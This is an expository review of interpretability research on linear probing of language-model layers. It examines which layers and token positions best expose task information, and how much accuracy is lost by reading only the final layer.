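Lombardo and colleagues found three phases in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models by looking at which directions their trained lenses relied on and how quickly these changed from one layer to the next. The phases took up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. In the last phase, large updates confined to relatively few directions align the winning candidate with the unembedding. Deeper models have a longer middle phase, but the last phase stays at roughly the same number of layers. If that holds more widely, the layers devoted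 to output make up a smaller fraction of a deep model than of a shallow one.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Proposed stage | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Nearby tokens combine into words and names | Attention is mostly local, and removing the first layer wrecks the output |
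| Feature engineering | The model builds up features of the text | Other studies find that probe accuracy rises here, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Many components together turn features into candidate tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | The model settles the final probabilities | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become the more numerous kind |

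Token-promoting neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth, and suppressing neurons are most common in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that the suppressing neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, which would make last-layer probing less effective. They also suggest that these neurons could rule out unsuitable tokens or adjust the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the logit lens shows the prediction becoming less certain in the final layers, so "sharpening" does not describe every case.

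Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, noting that the boundaries are blurred and that the averages may not fit any particular kind of token. The boundary between the second and third stages is also weakened by its partial reliance on the logit lens. Signs of the eventual prediction appear much earlier with the tuned lens, so some of the apparent jump at the midpoint may come from the states aligning with the unembedding's directions.

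### What the argument leaves open

The structural argument shows that training does not reward certain information in the final state, but that information may still be there. The residual connection can carry it up from an earlier layer, and training pushes the model to remove it only if it interferes with the prediction.

The model in Wu and colleagues' artificial task had such leftovers. Its final states still contained the sine of the current number and several of the earlier inputs, none of which were necessary for the output at that point. These leftovers did little harm because the output was a single number, and nearly every direction in the state could change without affecting it. A language model's unembedding has tens of thousands of rows, so a change in almost any direction affects the output, and leftovers probably do more harm in a real decoder.

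*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related argument that next-token training does not guarantee good memory, because each prediction usually depends on only a few earlier tokens. This is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give different final states, since the proof concerns whether information about the prompt is present in the state, not whether a linear probe can read it.

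Studies of tokens beyond the next one also disagree about the last layer. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) copied a single hidden state from one text into an unrelated prompt in GPT-J-6B and checked whether the model then produced the tokens that had followed in the original. With a specially trained prompt, this worked best at layer 14 of 28, recovering the token after the next with more than 48% accuracy. Some of the decline above that layer comes from the method. A state copied in at the last layer can't influence later tokens because no later layer attends to it, so the experiment provides little evidence about what that state contains. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the last layer of an eight-layer decoder held the most information about the model's decisions on both the next token and later ones. However, the study summarised those decisions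 using last-layer states, which may favour the last layer.

Engineers have already acted on the view that the last layer is too narrow. EAGLE-3 speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model checks together. Earlier versions gave the draft model only the large model's last-layer states, which Li and colleagues call "inherently limited to the next token". EAGLE-3 combines states from low, middle and high layers and runs about 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor. But its draft model was also trained with a new method and on much more data, so the speedup isn't due to the extra layers alone.

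Pretraining a model to predict more than one token ahead can weaken this argument. DeepSeek-V3 was trained this way, using an extra module that takes the main model's final states as input. This training encourages those states to hold information that isn't needed to predict the next token alone.

Even under ordinary next-token training, a label should remain in the final state wherever it affects the next token. After "The film was surprisingly", the choice between "good" and "dull" depends on the reviewer's opinion. The clearest case is a prompt whose answer is the label. Gupta and colleagues gave their models film-review sentences to classify as "positive" or "negative", so the label was the next token at the answer position. The two permitted answers usually rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and the remaining layers determined which one ranked first.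 In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, whatever the review, so for this model and task the answer was still unfinished in the layers just below the last.

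## Which token holds the information

The last layer has one state for every token of the text, so a probe that reads only that layer must still choose which states to use. In a decoder, this choice can matter as much as the choice of layer. The causal mask lets each state reflect only its own token and the ones before it, and pretraining does not train any particular token to represent the whole text, whereas BERT's next-sentence prediction trained CLS to do so.

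### What the causal mask rules out

*Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "bank" in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". A reader tells the two meanings apart by the words that follow. In a decoder, the causal mask hides those words from "bank", so its state is the same in both phrases at every layer, and no probe of that state can separate the two meanings.

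Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this effect word by word in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. They used five-word sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. They trained probes to predict a property of one of these words, such as whether the subject is animate, from the model's state at each word in turn. With BERT, the probes did well at all five positions. With Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a small decoder, the probes did badly when they read words that came before the one being predicted. Accuracy stayed fairly stable after the subject, so later words still carried information about whether it was animate.

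Removing the mask only partly solves the problem. When Feng and colleagues probed versions of the model with two-way attention and some extra training, the results improved for early words, but later words carried less information about the subject the further they were from it. Adding contrastive training largely reversed this decline. All of these probes read the final layer, partly because other studies do and partly because a state that has passed through every layer should, in theory, contain the most context.

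### The last token or an average

According to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), the last token is the most common choice for turning texts into vectors with a decoder because only it can draw on the whole text. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) also describes a compromise between the last token and a plain average, a weighted average that counts later tokens more heavily because they have more context.

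Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) show in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* that both averaging token states and using only the last token's state can cause problems. The first three words of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical states, so averaging makes the sentences look more alike than they are. Using the last token avoids this problem, but its state depends heavily on how the text ends. In an artificial test on Mistral 7B, last-token vectors matched sentences by meaning quite well until Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each sentence.

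On part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a collection of tests for text vectors, averaging the last layer of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B across tokens scored 45.9, and using only the last token scored 32.5. Many of the tests compare vectors directly by similarity, so this gap is not strong evidence against probing the last token. The two methods tied at 58.2 in the classification tests, which are the closest to probing because they train a linear classifier on the vectors. The gap came from other tests, such as document retrieval, where averaging scored 20.4 and the last token 2.6.

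A likely reason is that the last token's final state mostly reflects what might come after the text. A similarity measure counts every direction in that state, while a trained classifier can learn to ignore most of them. The choice between the two readouts therefore seems to matter less for probing than the overall scores suggest. Even for similarity, the difference mostly disappeared after contrastive fine-tuning, with the last token ahead by 64.0 to 63.0 on the full benchmark.

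Whether a probe works better on the last token or on an average over tokens depends on the label. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer slightly below the middle. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. For whether an answer to a question was true, probes on the last token scored 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging over the answer lowered this by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of Yelp reviews, averaging was better by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm here because sentiment is expressed throughout a review.

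Applying the last-token probe to every token and keeping the highest score reduced AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. A probe fitted at one position can therefore work poorly at others. The result is not a fair test of max pooling, because the probe was fitted only to last tokens.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which covers 17 properties of longer passages in three decoders, also found little difference on average between averaging over tokens and reading the last token. Averaging had a mean AUROC of 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the best of 19 pooling rules 0.780. The first token, which can't attend to anything after it, scored 0.502. Several properties had an average AUROC of only about 0.4, below chance, which suggests a problem with the test data, so the small gaps deserve little weight. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) probed for environmental, social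 and governance topics. The last token worked best for environmental topics, but taking the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens worked better for social and governance topics.

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token vectors get much worse as the input gets longer, while averages over all tokens are more stable. Its theoretical explanation is that an early token can affect the last state only through attention, and that this influence can shrink quickly as the number of layers grows. An average also includes the early token's own state.

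### When the label belongs to a few tokens

Sometimes the relevant information is concentrated in a few tokens in the middle of the text, so neither the last token nor an average is a good choice. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The models could answer freely, for example with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", so the last token often came well after the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to locate the exact answer, here "Hartford", and probed the last token of that answer.

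With Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 at the last generated token, 0.76 at the end of the question, and 0.85 at the exact answer tokens. Perhaps the probe works at the end of the question, before the model has answered, because that state reflects how well the model can answer such questions in general. In the main comparison, across two models and three datasets, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.18 higher at the exact answer than at the last generated token. Each position had its own layer, chosen on separate validation data, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap. Later work, such as *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), therefore starts from the exact answer tokens.

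### Repetition and prompting

A researcher can also change the input so that the chosen token can attend to more context. One method is to give the model the text twice and read the token from the second copy. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", the second "bank" can attend to the first "river", which the mask would hide if the text appeared only once.

Springer and colleagues checked that Mistral 7B, when given a text twice, carries information from the first copy into the second. They built sentences that began identically and then either paraphrased the rest of a reference sentence or departed from it. When they averaged the states of only the identical opening words in the second copy, the paraphrase was usually closer to the reference. The opening words were the same, so the difference had to come from the later words in the first copy. On the benchmark, repetition raised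 the score for averaged states from 45.9 to 55.1 and the classification score from 58.2 to 64.1. It also roughly doubles the computation.

Another method is to add a prompt that asks for a one-word summary and read the prompt's last token. This scored 55.0 overall and 66.0 on classification. The prompt makes the summary the next token, so the final state has to carry information about the text's meaning to predict it. However, the results depended more on the exact wording than those from repetition did. With a prompt, the probe also measures what the model computes when asked for a summary, which may differ from what its states contain after it has only processed the text.

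Context matters even for probes on single words. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. They gave the models each word by itself, in the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and in 50 natural sentences, averaging the states across those sentences. Context improved probe performance for every property. Performance tended to peak in later layers for words by themselves and varied less across layers for words in context. The choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

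### Word meaning in Llama 2

Liu, Kong and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that token position and layer interact, using Llama 2, a 32-layer decoder. Their test, Word in Context, involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 80%.

They compared the word's states directly rather than training a probe. For each pair of sentences, they computed the cosine similarity between the word's state in one and its state in the other, and answered "same meaning" if it exceeded a threshold. They chose a threshold for each layer using 638 development examples, then tested on 1,400 others. They also standardised the states, because the vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions, which makes similarities hard to compare.

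They read Llama 2's hidden states at the word itself, at the same word in the second copy of a repeated sentence, and at the final colon of a prompt asking what the word means "in one word". They also read BERT-large's hidden states at the word itself.

| Model and token read | Best layer | All words (%) | Nouns (%) | Verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word | 11 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 |
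| Llama 2, the word in the second copy | 8 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2, the end of the prompt | 21 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 |
| BERT-large, the word | 22 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Reading a different token raised Llama 2's best score by 9.1 points. Someone who compared Llama 2 with BERT-large only at the word would conclude that Llama 2 represents word meaning much worse. With the prompt, Llama 2 leads by 1.7 points, but on 1,400 examples that could be chance.

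The causal mask explains part of the initial gap. Verbs do worst when read in place, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing context. In their data, 19.2% of verbs came at the start of a sentence, with nothing before them, compared with 14.3% of nouns. Repetition raised accuracy by 6.9 points for verbs and 5.9 points for nouns.

Accuracy at the word itself rose through the lower layers and then fell in the upper ones, though it was still above chance at the last layer. The same pattern appeared in the second copy, where the mask hid nothing relevant, so missing context can't explain the decline.

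Liu and colleagues then read the token just before the word in the second copy, for example the "the" before the second "bank" in "the bank of the river the bank of the river". Accuracy at this token improved with depth. By then the model has already processed the sentence once, and its task at "the" is to predict "bank". As the upper layers increasingly represent the next token, information about the word fades at the word's own position and grows at the position before it. The apparent loss at the word's own token may therefore be partly a shift of information to the previous token.

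Accuracy at the end of the prompt also improved with depth, again because the next token there should express the word's meaning. The best layer was 21 of 32, so the rise can't have continued to the last layer, although Liu and colleagues call it monotonic. Without standardisation, the prompt scored 71.1% and its best layer was 28 instead of 21.

The experiment covers only English and one model, which was released in 2023 and is now old. It also relies on cosine similarity, so the fall at the word may overstate the loss of linear accessibility. As with Voita and colleagues' clusters, a trained linear probe might still find information that no longer dominates the states. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) does use trained linear probes, though for a simpler label, the identity of the token at each position. The probes were very accurate in the earliest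 layers. Their accuracy then declined, partly recovered, and fell again near the final layers.

### The text and the answer

A judgement about a whole text does not correspond to a single word that a probe could read. In their 2026 study of instructions, Waldis and colleagues probed both the input tokens (the text) and the output tokens (the answer) on five yes-or-no tasks with 5,000 texts each.

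| Task | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Whether a sentence is grammatical | "The patient care for Adam" (no) |
| StereoSet | Whether a text contains a stereotype | A strong or a weak man carries a couch |
| oLMpics | Whether the reasoning is consistent | "It was not manly, it was really unmanly" (yes) |
| EWOK | Whether a situation is plausible | Ali is 35 years older than Wei and is Wei's child (no) |
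| ToM | Whether a conclusion fits the story | A banana is where the story last put it (yes) |

At every layer, Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on the average state of the input tokens and, separately, on that of the output tokens. Their main experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They also varied the prompt by putting the instruction before or after the text, or by replacing it with four solved examples.

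In models with 28 or 32 layers, probe accuracy averaged over models and tasks peaked before the last layer, at around layer 15 for input tokens and layer 17 for output tokens. Waldis and colleagues interpret the short delay as information passing from the text to the answer.

Changing the prompt moved accuracy at the input tokens by at most 0.7 points in either direction, compared with 2.2 points at the output tokens. When the instruction comes after the text, the causal mask prevents it from affecting the input tokens. The small difference therefore means that putting the instruction first, where the text's tokens can attend to it, hardly changes how well a probe can read the label from them. The models seem to compute much of what a probe needs whether or not they are prompted for it.

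Waldis and colleagues then compared the probes' accuracy with the accuracy of the models' answers, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Across models, tasks and prompts, the correlation was 0.62 for probes at the output tokens and −0.15 for probes at the input tokens. Models whose input tokens allowed more accurate probing therefore did not tend to answer better.

The high correlation may arise partly because the output token is normally the model's own "yes" or "no", and a probe that recognises only that word will be right about as often as the model. Consistent with this, probes on the output tokens agreed with the model's answers most in the early layers, where a token's identity is easiest to read. The low correlation is only between overall accuracies. On individual texts, input probes correlated positively with the model's answers on all five tasks, from 0.15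 on ToM to 0.37 on BLiMP, though always more weakly than output probes.

### Information the model does not use

To test cause and effect, Waldis and colleagues blocked attention to the instruction in two ways. When no later token could attend to the instruction, answer accuracy fell by 58.0 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. When they blocked only the text from attending to the instruction, the answer could still draw on the instruction directly. Answer accuracy then fell by 4.0 points, and probe accuracy at the input tokens again fell by 0.8.

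The label therefore remained readable when the model had no access to the instruction and could no longer do the task. The information was present and linearly accessible, but the model didn't use it. Output probes also kept most of their accuracy when correct answers became rare, so they don't depend only on recognising a correct "yes" or "no".

The 58-point drop is an unreliable measure of how much judgement the models lost, because they mostly stopped producing a valid "yes" or "no". With the instruction first, they had been right about 66% of the time, so the drop left them at about 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate this loss of the answer format from a loss of the judgement itself.

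Another of their tests avoids much of this problem. They kept the instruction but reversed the labels, so the model had to answer "no" to an acceptable text. The model's accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, but probe accuracy changed little at either position. When they replaced the instruction with an irrelevant one, to count how often the letter "a" occurred, probe accuracy for the original label dropped by 10 points at the output tokens and only 2 at the input tokens. The task affects the states at the output tokens much more than those at the input tokens.

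The effect of the instruction also varied by task. When Waldis and colleagues blocked only the attention from the text to the instruction, accuracy on BLiMP fell by 13 points, so having the instruction available while processing the text did help the models with grammar. On ToM, the same block improved the answers by 6 points.

When a probe on the input tokens disagreed with the model's answer for an individual text, the most common case was that the probe was right and the answer was wrong. Waldis and colleagues suggest that a model can encode the right judgement and still fail to select the right output token. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that, on factual questions, a model's states could favour the correct answer even when the model consistently produced a wrong one.

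A correct probe does not prove that the model had already reached the right judgement. The probe learns from labelled examples what the researchers count as acceptable, while the model has only the prompt. The input states may contain clues that support the judgement without containing the judgement itself. It is therefore safer to treat an accurate input probe as poor evidence that the model will answer correctly, and a wrong answer as poor evidence that the information is missing.

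### Model families and scale

The contrast between input and output tokens appeared in all three model families, but the layer curves differed. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 peaked near the middle, while Qwen2.5 peaked in the upper third and then dropped more steeply near the top. Labels were slightly more readable in OLMo 2 than in Llama 3.1 at the input tokens, but clearly less readable at the output tokens. A ranking of these two models would depend on which tokens the probe reads.

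Waldis and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion. The peak was at higher layers in larger models. From the smallest to the largest model, their measure of readable information grew by 46% at the output tokens and 30% at the input tokens for Qwen2.5, and by 30% and 20% for OLMo 2. Training a base model to follow instructions also had its main effect at the output tokens.

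In Qwen2.5, the drop near the top became sharper as the models grew, at both input and output tokens. Probing only the last layer would therefore give a result further below the peak in a large Qwen model than in a small one, and would understate how much the larger models improve, as it did for BERT-large.

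## Where task information peaks in pretrained decoders

Yes-or-no judgements and word meanings were both easiest to read from layers before the last one. But those experiments covered only a few tasks, so they provide little evidence about how general the pattern is or how much accuracy is usually lost by reading the last layer. Other studies have compared all the layers on more tasks, more models or more kinds of label.

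### Thirty-two embedding tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as a text vector and scored it on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Their models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and the state-space model Mamba. Like the decoders, Mamba learns to predict the next token, but it carries a fixed-size running summary from one token to the next instead of attending to earlier tokens.

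On nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

These gains don't carry over directly to probing. Only ten of the 32 tasks are classification, the kind closest to probing. The other 22 compare vectors directly. Nine measure how similar two sentences are, six cluster texts, four rank candidate texts by relevance, and three test whether two texts match. Springer and colleagues' Mistral 7B results showed that a readout can do badly in such comparisons and still suit a trained classifier, so the top of the 2% to 16% range may overstate a linear probe's gain.

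Skean and colleagues think next-token training makes the middle layers stand out. To check this, they probed five image models on ImageNet. In four of them, accuracy kept rising towards the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it, and its accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer.

This is suggestive, but it rests on a single next-patch model. BERT isn't trained to predict the next token, yet some of its earlier layers also beat its last one in the 32-task comparison and in the older probing studies. Two of the four image models without a middle peak, BEiT and MAE, are trained much like BERT, by filling in hidden patches. Next-token training therefore can't be the only reason for a peak before the last layer.

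### Locating the answer in a long prompt

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, from linear probes trained on every layer of 21 models. Six were transformers (the attention-based design that GPT, Llama and BERT share), nine were state-space or similar recurrent models, and six were hybrids of the two.

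Hoang and colleagues used two retrieval tasks. In key-value lookup, the prompt lists 35 key-value pairs of random identifiers, and the model must return the value for a given key. In the document task, the prompt contains a question, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and 13 documents, one of which holds the answer. They placed the correct pair at 11 different positions and the correct document at seven. The probe had to identify that position from the state of the prompt's last token. Guessing scores 9.1% on key-value lookup and 14.3% on the document task.

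The probe predicts the answer's position rather than the answer itself. At the last token of the prompt, the model predicts the first token of the answer. Once the model has retrieved the answer, its position no longer matters for that prediction, so next-token training does not reward keeping the position in the final state. A last-layer probe is therefore especially likely to do badly on position. The drop could be smaller for labels such as sentiment, which often affect the next word.

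In all 42 combinations of model and task, accuracy peaked before the last layer. In 35 of them, the peak was between one third and two thirds of the model's depth. The results for the six transformers were as follows.

| Model | Lookup, peak layer (%) | Lookup, last layer (%) | Documents, peak layer (%) | Documents, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 89.7 (12 of 24) | 62.1 | 65.0 (9 of 24) | 29.3 |
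| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 82.1 (16 of 32) | 61.1 | 73.4 (13 of 32) | 38.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.3 (10 of 24) | 82.8 | 62.9 (9 of 24) | 39.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.8 (15 of 32) | 85.9 | 63.9 (11 of 32) | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 (10 of 32) | 99.8 | 75.8 (15 of 32) | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 (45 of 64) | 99.7 | 82.0 (55 of 64) | 77.0 |

On the document task, GPT-Neo-1.3B scored 50.7 points above guessing at its peak layer but 15.0 points above at its last layer, a drop of 35.7 points.

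Drops of this size can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B are about the same size and were trained on the same text collection. On the document task, GPT-Neo leads by 9.5 points when each model is probed at its peak layer, but Pythia leads by 6.2 points at the last layer.

The decline also occurs in models without attention. Across the nine state-space and recurrent models, average accuracy fell from 65.0% at the peak to 49.5% at the last layer on key-value lookup, and from 43.1% to 28.9% on the document task. In the hybrids, it fell from 99.0% to 92.9% on lookup and from 60.1% to 40.4% on the document task. All these models are trained to predict the next token, so the training target may contribute to the decline, but the experiment included no model with a different target for comparison.

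### Why the drop differs between models

The last two rows of the table look quite different from the first four. On key-value lookup, Llama loses only 0.2 points and Qwen only 0.3. On the document task, Llama loses 23.9 points but Qwen only 4.9.

The Llama model is instruction-tuned, so its results don't describe pretraining alone. The Qwen model is a base model, but it is more than ten times the size of the GPT-Neo and Pythia models and also differs from them in depth, training data and age. This comparison doesn't isolate which of these differences makes its drop smaller.

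In the judgement tasks of Waldis and colleagues, task information dropped more sharply by the last layer in larger Qwen2.5 models, so larger models do not always keep more of it there. The two studies used different labels and read different tokens, so a small drop on one label is poor evidence that a model's last layer is a safe choice for another label.

Part of the difference between the two tasks may come from a ceiling on accuracy. A linear probe is right whenever the correct label gets the highest score, by any margin. In Llama, position on key-value lookup is so easy to read at layer 10 that the state could lose much of this information before the probe made a mistake. The 99.8% accuracy at the last layer shows that the label is still easy to read there, but some of the information may have been lost. High peak accuracy doesn't always prevent a drop, however, since Pythia-2.8B peaked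 at 99.8% on the same task and still lost 13.8 points.

Pooling also affects the size of the drop. Hoang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, averaging over all tokens instead of using the last token. For GPT-Neo-1.3B on the document task, the drop shrank from 35.7 points to 10.9. But averaging lowered accuracy both at the peak, from 65.0% to about 37%, and at the last layer, from 29.3% to 26.5%. The drop shrank because the peak fell much more than the last layer did, so the size of a drop is hard to interpret without the accuracies.

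The method could exaggerate some of the drops. Hoang and colleagues took the last layer's state after the model's final normalisation, but took earlier layers' states before it. Normalisation can change a state's scale considerably, and they trained all their probes with the same learning rate and the same penalty on large weights, which may suit one scale better than another. This could account for part of a gap, but it doesn't explain why the same Llama model loses almost nothing on one task and 23.9 points on the other.

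### How the peak moves with the label

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani compared two kinds of label, lexical identity and inflection, in 25 models and six languages. The models ranged from BERT-base to the decoder Qwen2.5-7B. Lexical identity is which word a token belongs to, regardless of its form, and inflection is the grammatical form the word takes. For "walked", the lexical identity is "walk" and the inflection is the past tense.

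Linear probes could read inflection throughout the models. Lexical identity was prominent in the early layers but became harder to read with depth. Probing only the last layer would therefore measure inflection fairly but understate lexical identity, even for the same token in the same model.

The structural argument may explain this. Inflection often restricts what can come next, as when a plural noun requires "are" instead of "is". The exact noun matters mostly through the words it makes likely, and the final state can represent those without keeping the noun easy to identify. The number of possible labels may also matter. Inflection has only a few values, such as singular and plural, while lexical identity has thousands, so a probe has to make much finer distinctions to recover the exact word.

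*Echoes of BERT*, another version of Li and Subramani's study, examined eight linguistic tasks in 25 models. It found much the same order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for BERT, with parts of speech and grammatical dependencies in early layers, named entities and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations between entities in later layers. The order also held in newer decoders such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

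If this order is reliable, reading the last layer should reduce probing performance least for labels that appear late, such as coreference. The older BERT results fit this prediction, since coreference had one of the smallest drops in both BERT-base and BERT-large.

But the broad groups don't reliably predict where individual labels peak. Li and Subramani's order puts discourse, meaning the connections that run through a text, in the later layers. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) tested a different discourse label, the relation between two statements, such as whether one gives the cause of the other. Probe accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, levelled off around layers 10 to 15, and then fell by about 5% to 10% in the later layers. Relations that structure a text or manage its topic were easier to read than causal and temporal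 ones, and peaked between about layers 5 and 15. Although coreference and discourse relations both depend on more than one part of a text, the peak layer for one can't be inferred from the peak layer for the other.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on grammatical knowledge in language models, including 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to read. The most common answer was the middle layers, which seems to contradict the claim that syntax comes early. Some of the disagreement is over terminology, since the review notes that studies differ on where "middle" ends and "upper" begins. It also notes that studies usually find syntax to be stronger in the middle layers but still present in others.

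*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) summarises two earlier results that cast further doubt on assigning each kind of information to particular layers. The first is that grammatical features are spread throughout GPT-2, and their location varies with sentence complexity. The second is that some reported differences between layers may be artefacts of word position and training dynamics. For example, if a label tends to occur at certain positions in a sentence, a probe might do well at layers where position is easy to read.

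Whole-text tasks also vary in which layer works best. Batra and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them encoders, and 42.2% of the runs on single-text classification peaked in the first third of the layers. For multiple-choice questions, the peaks were spread evenly over the three thirds. Always probing the middle layer would miss the peak in many of these cases, though it would probably do better than probing the last layer on labels like the position of an answer.

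### Labels that stay readable at the last layer

A last-layer readout can work in a decoder, as it did for inflection and key-value lookup in the two larger transformers. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, report a case in which the last layers were the best.

Raja and Vats probed three versions of GPT-2 to identify whether a prompt's task was judging sentiment, adding numbers or answering a factual question. They averaged the states over all tokens, trained a linear probe on each layer, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, accuracy climbed sharply after the midpoint and levelled off near 90% in the final layers. In the standard GPT-2, it rose steadily with depth. In DistilGPT2, a compressed version with six layers, it peaked at around layers 5 and 6, which are the last two,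 although Raja and Vats describe this peak as being in the middle.

The direction of these results makes sense because the kind of task strongly affects what comes next, such as a number after a sum or a word like "positive" after a review. Next-token training should therefore favour keeping information about the task type in the last layer's states, at least near the end of the prompt.

The experiment is weak evidence, however. In a separate test in the same paper, last-layer accuracy averaged 73% for GPT-2 medium, well short of 90%. It averaged 60% for GPT-2 and 67% for DistilGPT2. Raja and Vats used artificial prompts, and a sum, a review and a factual question share so few words that a probe should be able to separate them almost perfectly at any layer. Accuracies this low suggest that the probes had too few training examples, so the shape of the curves may also be unreliable.

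The hybrid models that Hoang and colleagues tested are better evidence that the last layer can keep a label readable. Falcon-H1-1.5B, which runs attention and a state-space component side by side in every layer, fell only from 100.0% to 99.6% on key-value lookup, but from 58.9% to 42.3% on the document task. As with Llama, the readout was the same for both tasks, so the difference must come from the task. Matching random identifiers exactly seems to leave a much clearer trace than searching for a relevant document, and that trace can survive to the last layer even though the prediction no longer depends on it.

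### How much of the gap could be chance

A peak-to-final drop compares the highest accuracy measured at any layer with the accuracy at the last layer. Even if every layer were equally good, some other layer would usually score higher than the last one by chance. The possible size of this selection bias is simple to calculate.

Suppose that a probe has a true accuracy of 70% at every layer and that the researcher tests it on 500 examples. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error in the result, is:

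√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points

If the model has 32 layers with independent, normally distributed random errors, the highest error is on average about 2.1 standard errors above zero. The best layer would therefore appear to reach about 74%, and the researcher would report a drop of roughly 4 points where none exists.

In practice the layers are not independent. The probes face the same test examples, and neighbouring layers have similar states because each layer only adds an update to the one before. If an example is unusually hard, it is likely to be hard at most layers, which lowers the peak and the last layer together and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of r, the expected false drop becomes:

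false drop ≈ √(1 − r) × 4 points

Assuming a correlation of 0.8, which is an invented but plausible figure, this is a little under 2 points. A gain of one or two points on a test set of this size may therefore be only noise. A drop of 20 points is about ten standard errors, far more than choosing among a few dozen layers could produce by chance.

Averaging over many tasks does not remove the selection bias if the researcher picks a new best layer for each task. Random errors in single scores cancel out in an average, but picking the highest score biases the result upward on every task. The drop of 1.6 points that Batra and colleagues measured in four small decoders is an average of this kind, so selection may account for much of it. Choosing one layer by its average score over all tasks reduces this bias. Skean and colleagues plot such averages for each layer, but they describe no separate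 data for choosing the best one. Selection could explain part of a 2% gain but is unlikely to explain a 16% gain.

Selecting the best layer also weakens claims about how often earlier layers outperform the last one. If all the layers of a 24-layer model were equally good, an earlier layer would still score highest 23 times out of 24, so finding that one does on nearly every task is close to what chance would produce. Chance could also explain why all 42 peaks in these 21 models fall before the last layer. If each peak were equally likely to fall on any layer, all 42 would miss the last layer about a quarter of the time, given the models' depths.

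The location of the peaks is much harder to explain by chance. If all layers were equally likely to be the peak, about 14 of the 42 peaks would fall in the middle third, but Hoang and colleagues found 35 there. Most of the drops are also large enough to count as evidence against chance.

Hoang and colleagues took two precautions that limit the bias. They chose each peak layer by its validation accuracy, averaged over five random splits. This does not fully remove the bias, because an example used for validation in one split could be used for testing in another. They also shuffled the labels to remove any real signal, and found that the best layer's accuracy was never more than 0.8 points above chance in any model on either task.

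The shuffled labels probably understate the noise on the document task. Its 18,872 prompts are versions of only 337 questions, so each test set covers about 67 questions. With the real labels, a probe may tend to get all versions of a question right or wrong together, which would make its score as noisy as one from a much smaller test set. Shuffling the labels breaks this link between versions.

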